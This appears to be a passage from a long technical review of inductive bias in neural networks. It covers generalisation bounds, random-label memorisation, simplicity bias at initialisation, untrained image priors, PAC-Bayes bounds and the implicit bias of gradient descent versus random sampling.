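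The figure of 250 also relied on the assumption that some "and" rule is perfect. Without that assumption, a similar bound requires about 5,100 examples to come within ten percentage points of the best rule in the class. Uniform convergence means that a class with no good rule will show a high training error, so a user can at least detect the problem.

We can work out from the theory how small a class has to be, but not which small class to choose. The two families of 361 functions from Ebtekar and colleagues are both small enough to limit overfitting, which is when a rule does much better on its training examples than on new cases. But each underfits most samples from the other's function, meaning it can't match even the training examples.

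A designer can avoid committing to a single class of rules by ranking several. In structural risk minimisation, the learner minimises its training error plus a penalty that is larger for rules from classes with a higher VC dimension. This is a preference bias with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds for any ranking but is weak for low-ranked rules, so the learner may need a lot of data if the designer ranked the right class low. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

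### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied a related trade-off to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Their "bias" is statistical bias, not inductive bias. Variance measures how much a learner's prediction changes from one training set to another. For squared error, at any one input,

average squared error = (average prediction − true value)² + variance,

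with a further term for noise if the labels themselves are unpredictable.

Suppose a papaya's true taste score is 6 out of 10. A flexible learner, trained on four different sets of papayas, predicts 4, 8, 5 and 9. Its average prediction is 6.5, so its squared bias is only 0.25, but its variance of 4.25 brings its average squared error to 4.5. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts 5 has a squared bias of 1 and no variance, so its average squared error on this papaya is 1, lower than the flexible learner's.

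An inductive bias that suits the task can reduce variance without adding statistical bias, but an unsuitable one adds statistical bias that more data may not remove. Geman and his co-authors argued that a network flexible enough to learn almost anything would have high variance, so hard tasks such as vision would require impractically large training sets. They concluded that designers should build important properties of the task into the network. On this view, a network with many more weights than training examples should predict badly unless something constrains it.

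### Networks that can fit noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same architectures with the same settings on random labels. Because the random labels had no connection with the photographs, the networks could fit them only by memorizing the label for each photograph.

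The networks learned the list. The table gives the results of training without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. The small versions of Inception and AlexNet used here are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two networks are fully connected, so every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. All four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

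| Network | Adjustable numbers | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

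Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful about new photographs. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for them.

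Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's training set, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

The finite-class formula is not useful here. If a computer stores each of the smallest network's 1,209,866 weights as a 32-bit number, the class is finite, but with the ε and δ used above, the formula requires about 268 million examples. The VC dimension is not useful either. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match coin-toss labels on a given set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues expected it to be close to its maximum for these networks, so bounds based on it would give no useful guarantee.

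### Why the bias must be mostly a preference

The random-label experiment shows that these architectures exclude very few ways of labelling the training images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every one. Suppose 40,000 of the labels are true and 10,000 are random. A network that fits them all is right about the 40,000 photographs and wrong about roughly nine in ten of the others. The architecture can therefore express a function that fits 40,000 true examples perfectly and fails on most of 10,000 others, and training can find it. Yet an Inception network trained only on true labels gets most new photographs right. Since its hypothesis class includes the bad function, the learner must favour better ones that fit the training data equally well, so its bias must be mostly a preference bias.

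The differences between the networks in the table support this. All four can fit the true labels, and can fit random ones almost perfectly, so how much they can fit does not explain why Inception is over 30 percentage points more accurate on new photographs than either fully connected network.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that training does not narrow what an architecture can express to a small class of functions. The networks fitted the random labels by the same training procedure, so the functions that training can reach must be very varied too. Designers can also add restraint through explicit regularisation, meaning techniques added to training to discourage overfitting, but Zhang and colleagues found that these helped only modestly. Random cropping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to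 89.05%. In one exception to the ease of fitting noise, AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

The experiment does not rule out every explanation in the classical style. Some bounds depend on the data and the function learned, so they can differ between true and random labels. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such bounds explain practical networks, because there are significant negative results and some positive ones. But such a bound shows only that the learned function belongs to a small favoured set. It does not explain why training finds functions in that set, and the usual suggestion is a preference for simple ones.

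Later work also changed how researchers understood the trade-off. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* recounts how Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) gradually enlarged several kinds of model. Test error first fell, then rose as the models approached the size needed to fit their training data exactly, as the classical account predicts. When the models grew larger still, error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern known as double descent. Alicia Curth and colleagues (2023) argued that for several of these methods the second descent disappears if capacity is measured properly, but they did not address deep networks. For deep networks, at least, a larger hypothesis class can accompany better predictions, so its size is a poor guide to the strength of the learner's bias.

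### Measuring the required bias in bits

If the bias is mostly a preference, its strength depends on how often a learner would find a good function without it. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) measure the bias a task requires in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*. They start with a pool of functions already trained on the task's data and estimate the probability p that a function drawn at random from the pool reaches a chosen error rate on test data. The required bias is −log₂ p. If one function in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits of bias beyond what the training data and the choice of pool provide.

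They compared a pool of fully connected networks with a much broader pool of smooth functions, known as a Gaussian kernel space. The networks had nine hidden layers and were trained from different initial weights, with the examples in different orders. The handwritten digits of MNIST required 2,568 bits of bias in the kernel space but only 37.6 among the networks. CIFAR-10 required 2,670 bits in the kernel space and 327.3 among the networks. Choosing to use a neural network therefore supplied most of the bias these tasks needed. It helped much less on Omniglot, where the system sees one example of each of five characters and has to say which of them a new image shows. That task required 2,857 bits in the kernel space and 1,925.6 among the networks.

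These numbers are less exact than the paper's title suggests. They depend on the pool, as the gap between the two columns of results shows, so no task has a required bias in itself. The network figures also come from just 100 trained networks. A bias of 37.6 bits means that about one network in 200 billion would be good enough. That is too rare to observe in a sample of 100, so Boopathy and colleagues fitted a scaled chi-squared distribution to the errors they did observe and estimated the probability from its far tail. Their mathematical justification for using this distribution assumes a model that is linear in its weights, which deep networks are not. A small error in the distribution's shape could change the answer by many bits.

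The same method can estimate how much bias a given model provides, by using that model's own error rate as the target. Some of the results look wrong. AlexNet gets 0 bits on CIFAR-10, which would mean that its convolutional design adds nothing to a fully connected network, but Zhang and colleagues found it over 20 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected network. A likely cause is that Boopathy and colleagues estimated squared errors by subtracting published accuracies from 1, which is only a rough approximation.

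Estimates also differ enormously between methods. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) put an upper bound of about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ bits on the bias MNIST requires, trillions of times the later figure for the kernel space. Both methods rank the four tasks they share in the same order, with Omniglot the most demanding and balancing a pendulum the least, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes a different quantity, the mismatch between a learner's bias and the bias a task needs, but leaves open exactly how this relates to the earlier measures.

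Measuring bias in bits also doesn't show which functions a learner prefers. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to recover that preference as a penalty, like those engineers deliberately add to the loss. If training stops when another step would still lower the loss, they treat the network as if a hidden penalty were pushing back with equal force. They then search a family of penalties chosen in advance for the one that best matches that force. When they trained models with a known penalty, the method recovered it. It also showed that stopping training early acts like a penalty on the squares of the weights, as theorists had predicted.

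When the true penalty is unknown, Rudoler and colleagues check their estimate by replacing the feature they are studying with the estimated penalty and retraining to see whether the same network results. This check works for early stopping and for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because a network can train without either. It is harder to apply to the architecture as a whole, because removing the architecture leaves no network to train.

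## Do neural networks prefer some functions before they see any data?

Most widely used neural networks prefer simple functions before they see any data. A network with random, untrained weights computes a simple function far more often than we would get one by picking at random from all functions. This may explain much of the preference bias suggested by the random-label experiment, because simple functions take up a large share of the weight settings that training searches through. The preference varies in strength with the network's design and helps only on tasks whose answers are simple in the same sense.

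### From weights to functions

A network's weights determine its function, but many different settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two intermediate units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

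A single unit is enough to show how uneven this map can be. Suppose the unit looks at two yes-or-no features of a papaya, soft and yellow, each counting as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes w₁ × soft + w₂ × yellow + b and labels the papaya tasty if the result is positive. There are four kinds of papaya, so there are 16 possible rules, and an even spread would give each rule 6.25%. Now draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero:

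- "Every papaya is tasty" comes up 27.7% of the time.
- "Every papaya is tasty except the soft yellow ones" comes up 1.5% of the time.
- "A papaya is tasty if it is soft or yellow but not both" never comes up.

A single unit can't express the "but not both" rule, and this limit is a restriction bias. It can express 14 of the 16 rules, but random weights produce some of these much more often than others. The unit calls every papaya tasty as long as b is positive and the weights are not too negative. It rejects just the soft yellow ones only if both weights are negative, each too small to cancel b alone but large enough to cancel it together. Few settings meet that second condition.

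### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a larger network. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They checked that the network could express almost all of them, then drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

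Some functions appeared again and again in the ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and the draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The observed frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. Under this law, the function of rank r has a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸ rather than a value fitted to the data. By this formula, the most common function appears about 1.1% of the time, more than 10³⁶ times the uniform rate. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

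Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated most of that range, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. But they directly observed some functions appearing repeatedly, which is enough to rule out anything like an even spread.

### How to measure simplicity

The functions that appeared often were simple. The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million coin tosses usually has to contain them all. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so researchers approximate it. The length also depends on the programming language, which can matter a great deal for an object as small as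 a function of seven inputs.

Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 digits, its outputs for all 128 inputs in a fixed order, and measured how well the string compressed. They used the Lempel-Ziv method, which reads along a string and builds a dictionary of the patterns in it. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. Probability also correlated with other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, although the measures did not agree perfectly.

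They expected this result because of an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit. The limit applies to many simple maps, including the one from an RNA sequence to its folded shape. It does not prove that a particular map is biased, only what form a bias would take, so the counting experiment was still necessary. (A similar weighting appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines critically.)

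### Weakening the preference

Networks that favour simple functions also tend to generalise well, but another property of the networks might be responsible. To find out, researchers have to change the preference and see whether generalisation changes with it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this and to calculate the expected result.

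They start from Bayes' rule. For a function f and a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

The prior, P(f), is how often random weights produce f. It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the data. The likelihood, P(S | f), is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. Among the functions that fit, relative probability therefore depends only on the prior. Real training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss instead of drawing them at random, and the optimiser may add its own bias. But Mingard and colleagues used the formula, with some approximations, to predict how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be, and their predictions captured the main trends.

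Researchers varied the prior by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum before passing the result on. Most modern networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoothed version such as GELU. The older tanh function maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. In a deep tanh network, large initial weights create a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Random weights then produce simple functions less often.

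Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 different initialisations. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 generalised much better on simple target functions than those with a standard deviation of 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The networks with small initial weights typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with large initial weights typically learned more complex ones.

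Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with large initial weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This preference was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2ᴷ for a complexity of K bits. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and functions of 20 bits are together as likely as functions of 100 bits. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the 100-bit functions are together about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit ones. In the networks with small initial weights, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity.

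Another of their experiments connects this preference to the classical theory. They set an upper limit on complexity and discarded every function above it, which turns part of the bias into a restriction. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error of the learner that picks at random, as the classical formula for finite classes predicts. It hardly changed the error of the networks with a strong preference, because they rarely picked the complex functions.

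The pattern also appeared in fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger initial weights and more layers both led to worse predictions. This evidence is less conclusive because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods for such large problems, and changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds.

### Which design choices matter

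Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights and two numbers as input. They evaluated each network at every point on a grid and drew its function as a grey image. Simple functions give smooth images, while complex ones look more like television static. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves needed to build the image, the order of the polynomials needed, and Lempel-Ziv compression, and the three measures agreed closely.

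Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of how many layers they had or how large their weights were. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. This is because doubling the weights and offset of a ReLU unit doubles its output without moving the bend in its response, while doubling those of a tanh unit makes its output switch more abruptly between −1 and 1.

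The table lists the effects that Teney and colleagues found.

| Design choice | Effect on the typical complexity of a random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Lower |
| Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer | Lower |
| Wider layers | None |
| Larger weights | Higher, but not with plain ReLU |
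| More layers | Higher, but not with plain ReLU |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | Higher |

Widening a layer lets a network express more functions, yet it did not change which ones random weights favoured.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless for prediction, much like Mitchell's unbiased learner.

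The same design choices affect transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text it processes). The sequences were fairly repetitive, although a model with random weights could just as well have produced random ones. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences even simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex.

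Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a program to find the best activation function for each task. On image tasks, it found functions nearly identical to ReLU and GELU, which engineers had already chosen by trial and error. On several other tasks, functions that made the network favour more complex answers did better.

These experiments are direct evidence that the choice of design changes the inductive bias. They also support part of the stronger claim that designers can choose a particular bias and get it, since designers can raise or lower the preferred complexity. But two activation functions can score the same on complexity and still produce visibly different patterns, and nobody yet has a good way to specify those patterns.

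### Repairing photographs with an untrained network

Researchers had seen signs of a built-in preference in image restoration before most of these experiments. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues repaired each damaged photograph using a convolutional network trained on no image other than the damaged one.

1. Give the network random weights and a fixed random input, from which it produces an image.
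2. Apply the known type of damage to that image, for example by deleting the pixels that are missing from the photograph.
3. Compare the result with the damaged photograph, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference.
4. Repeat this many times, stop early, and keep the network's image as it was before step 2.

Any colours in the missing region would match the damaged photograph equally well. The network still fills the region with something plausible, and it can't have learned how to do so from other photographs.

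*DeepRED* (2019) summarises how the method compared with others. It removed noise slightly less well than CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method. It enlarged photographs much better than bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, but less well than networks trained on large collections of images. It filled in missing regions much better than a method based on sparse coding, which builds images from a few standard patterns.

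Researchers then applied untrained networks to other problems, including accelerated MRI, where a scanner takes fewer measurements to save time. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) reports that these networks can give better MRI images than sparsity-based methods. The main difficulty is that a network fitted for too long reproduces the noise along with the picture. *Priors in Deep Image Restoration and Enhancement* (2022) reports that most follow-up work designs new architectures or tries to prevent this overfitting. *SDIP* (2024) still describes such algorithms as "often far from mature", mainly because the network starts out random.

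"Untrained" is a loose description, since gradient descent fits the weights to the one damaged photograph, so the repairs depend on the optimiser and the stopping point as well as the architecture. Experiments that only draw random weights don't have this complication.

### Does simplicity explain good predictions?

Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this line of research leaves an explanatory gap. The classical guarantees for small hypothesis classes hold even if every function in the class is complicated, and they don't depend on the world being simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function a network learns, and the three know of no theorem that connects this to good generalisation. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an application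 of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

The best reply uses a theorem that does not mention simplicity. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. Suppose that training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, their average error ε on new cases from the same source satisfies

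−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about performance on new cases that depends on P(U), the total prior probability a learner gives to functions that fit the training data. If random weights are relatively likely to fit the training labels, the trained network will probably do well on new cases. The bound does not assume that the world is simple, and researchers can estimate P(U) from the training set.

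Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the error bound for 10,000 images sorted into two groups, so that guessing would be wrong half the time. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the actual error was 32.0%. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound was 51.8%, which is worse than guessing. The MNIST bound implies that random weights fit all 10,000 labels with a probability, P(U), of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. If every labelling were equally likely, the probability would be far smaller, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. When they replaced more of the labels with random ones, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and both the bound and the actual error rose.

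Sterkenburg and his co-authors point out that a bound of this kind is tight only when the prior happens to suit the problem, so a tight bound still depends on an assumption about the problem. They are right that the theorem doesn't explain why photographs suit these networks. But it lets researchers replace a general assumption about the world with one they can check for each network and dataset, and the check succeeds for several datasets.

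The remaining question is why networks' preference for simple functions matches real data. One answer is that the world itself is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that this is a very strong metaphysical claim, and that it can't explain the success of machine learning if that success is also the evidence for it. Another answer is that people help create the match by how they collect and organise data, which is more plausible for a curated set of photographs than for text gathered from the internet. A third is that each domain has its own regularities. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) argue that real photographs have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are good at exploiting. If so, there may be no general reason to prefer simple functions, only a separate reason in each domain where the preference works.

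### Tasks on which the preference hurts

Experiments on other tasks fit this more limited view. In one test in *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave networks a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The correct label depended on the remainder when the sum of the numbers was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label flip more often as the sum grows, so the function is more complex. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. In the other versions, they could fit every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions when the researchers multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant. The more complex versions needed a larger constant. Other activation functions failed whatever the constant, so matching the network's bias to the complexity of the task helps but is not enough.

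A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn a shortcut, a simple pattern that works on the training data but not elsewhere. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, with labels that matched both the digit and the colour. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Those with an intermediate preference were best at using the digit, and those that preferred still more complex functions were worse at it. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades, because such solutions probably depend on superficial features.

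But unreliable patterns are not always simple. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes images with watermarks that predict the label only in certain settings. A network can use these watermarks only by memorising many different patterns. In the paper's theory, a preference for simplicity keeps a network from relying on them when training data are limited.

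Even within image classification, the best strength for a model's simplicity preference depends on the task. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted this preference in CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Models with a stronger preference did better on images unlike their training data, while those with a weaker one better resisted direct adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause mistakes. As the researchers adjusted one model, an earlier measure of simplicity stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their own rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Results about simplicity in large models therefore depend heavily on the choice of measure.

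Standard transformers are also a compromise between tasks. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the main non-linear functions inside a small transformer with ones tuned to a particular task, then retrained the weights from scratch. The new designs learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the original. Most of the benefits did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the original. The gains on English text and computer code were small but consistent, and they carried over much better between datasets.

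## Does the bias come from the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights?

All three contribute, and how much each one matters depends on the other two. In a small linear model we can work out each contribution exactly. In deep networks, researchers have tried to isolate the optimiser's share by replacing the optimiser with random sampling, drawing weights until some happen to fit the training data. In most of these experiments the sampled networks predict much better than chance, but not as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

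### Two weights and one example

A linear model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If its only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions.

The loss is the squared error, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Because the second input is twice the first, the loss is always twice as steep in w₂ as in w₁, so each step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much. Starting from (3, 0) with a step size of 0.05, training goes as follows.

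1. The weights (3, 0) give the answer 3, which is too low by 2.
2. The first step leads to (3.2, 0.4), which gives 4.
3. The second step leads to (3.3, 0.6), which gives 4.5.
4. The error keeps halving, and the weights approach (3.4, 0.8), which gives 5.

Starting from (0, 0), the same procedure ends at the weights (1, 2), which also give 5. But on the new input (2, −1), the weights (1, 2) give 0 and the weights (3.4, 0.8) give 6.

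Adding 1 to w₁ and 2 to w₂ changes the answer on (2, −1) by 2 − 2 = 0. Gradient descent only ever moves the weights in that proportion, so training can't affect this answer at all. The model that started at (3, 0) answered 6 before it saw any data, and it still answers 6 afterwards. A linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples has at least 900 independent directions like this, in which the starting weights decide everything. (Weight decay would slowly erase their influence by shrinking the weights in every direction.)

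Changing the optimiser or the wiring also changes the answer, as the table shows. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running measure of how steep the loss has been for that weight. Here that cancels the factor of two, so both weights move by almost the same amount.

| Optimiser | Start | Wiring | Final weights on x₁ and x₂ | Answer on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | Plain | (1, 2) | 0 |
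| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | Plain | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | Plain | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | Second input multiplied by 10 | (0.01, 2.49) | −2.47 |
| Gradient descent | Any | Both inputs share one weight | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

Sharing a weight is a restriction bias, and convolutional networks share weights on a much larger scale. Multiplying the second input by 10 leaves the model able to express every linear function it could before, but gradient descent then relies almost entirely on that input because using it reduces the loss much faster.

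### What gradient descent prefers

Researchers call the optimiser's contribution its implicit bias, because nobody writes it into the loss. For linear regression with too few examples to determine the weights, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, which is the length of the weights drawn as an arrow. In the example, (1, 2) has length 2.24 and (3.4, 0.8) has length 3.49. Every other solution is (1, 2) plus some multiple of (2, −1), which always makes the arrow longer.

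In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. The usual classification loss approaches zero as the model's scores grow but never reaches it, so gradient descent enlarges the weights indefinitely. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights, and Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

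An example's effect on the weights falls exponentially as its score rises, so an example with a score of 5 has about 148 times the effect of one with a score of 10. Late in training, nearly all the change in the weights therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and it moves the boundary away from them.

This result holds for any starting weights, because the weights keep growing until the initial ones are negligible by comparison. But this can take a very long time. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the distance reached after a million steps therefore takes about a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why predictions often keep improving after a model classifies every training example correctly.

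Other optimisers are biased towards different solutions. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, always the one for which the loss is steepest, and it maximises a margin that measures distance differently. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), labelled positive, and both methods start from zero. Gradient descent's weights point along (1, 2), so it labels the new input (3, −1) positive. Coordinate descent changes only the second weight, so it labels the same input negative.

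These theorems are about linear models, and there is no equally complete account for deep networks. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reviews several partial findings about stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few randomly chosen training examples instead of all of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that large steps lead to low-rank features, meaning that the network represents its inputs with relatively few independent patterns. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient descent on the whole training set can do about as well with some explicit regularisation, so the randomness isn't essential.

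Another line of research concerns flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research in which instabilities during training pushed gradient descent towards such solutions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider the link between flatness and good generalisation fairly robust, despite known counterexamples, while Peleg and Hein call the relevance of flatness unclear.

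### The volume hypothesis

Flat solutions also take up more room in the space of possible weights, so gradient descent may find good solutions simply because most solutions are good. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that don't. If so, any optimiser that doesn't favour bad solutions should do well, and the bias comes mostly from the architecture.

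One experiment tested whether the bias comes from the optimiser by replacing stochastic gradient descent with a deliberately crude method called guess and check. This method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights. They had to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs after training on 2 to 32 examples. Bad solutions existed, because the same network could fit every training example and get all 10,000 test examples wrong. Guess and check nevertheless produced networks that generalised about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

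That comparison included only networks with similar training losses. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent does much better without this restriction, because most of the networks found by guess and check have higher losses. They also got similar results on larger training sets with other optimisers that don't use gradients, but they note that those experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

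The training sets were tiny because guessing takes so many attempts. Tossing a coin for each label gets all of 32 labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Random networks may do better or worse than coin tosses, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started stochastic gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. Training then practically stops, with the boundary still close to the examples.

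Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNet models on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, against 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check gained nothing from the smaller weights, because in these ReLU networks multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number changes the size of the scores but not which class scores highest.

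They also started stochastic gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks fitted all the training examples, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The optimiser was therefore moving from typical solutions to better, less common ones.

Wider networks improved the results of stochastic gradient descent but hardly affected those of guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Even the narrowest network had weights that generalised well. Stochastic gradient descent found them with 400 training examples, but not with a few dozen or fewer. Extra layers made guess and check worse, and stochastic gradient descent worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, and caution that the effect may apply only to very small training sets.

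### Counting the solutions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Across four tasks, the most common kind of network at low training loss generally performed better on test data than networks trained by conventional methods such as stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000 units.

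*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a similar advantage in robustness for networks sampled by the simulation method. All the networks had first learned modular arithmetic. After they were made to memorise noisy data as well, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%. An optimiser can thus make a network less robust in a way that doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy.

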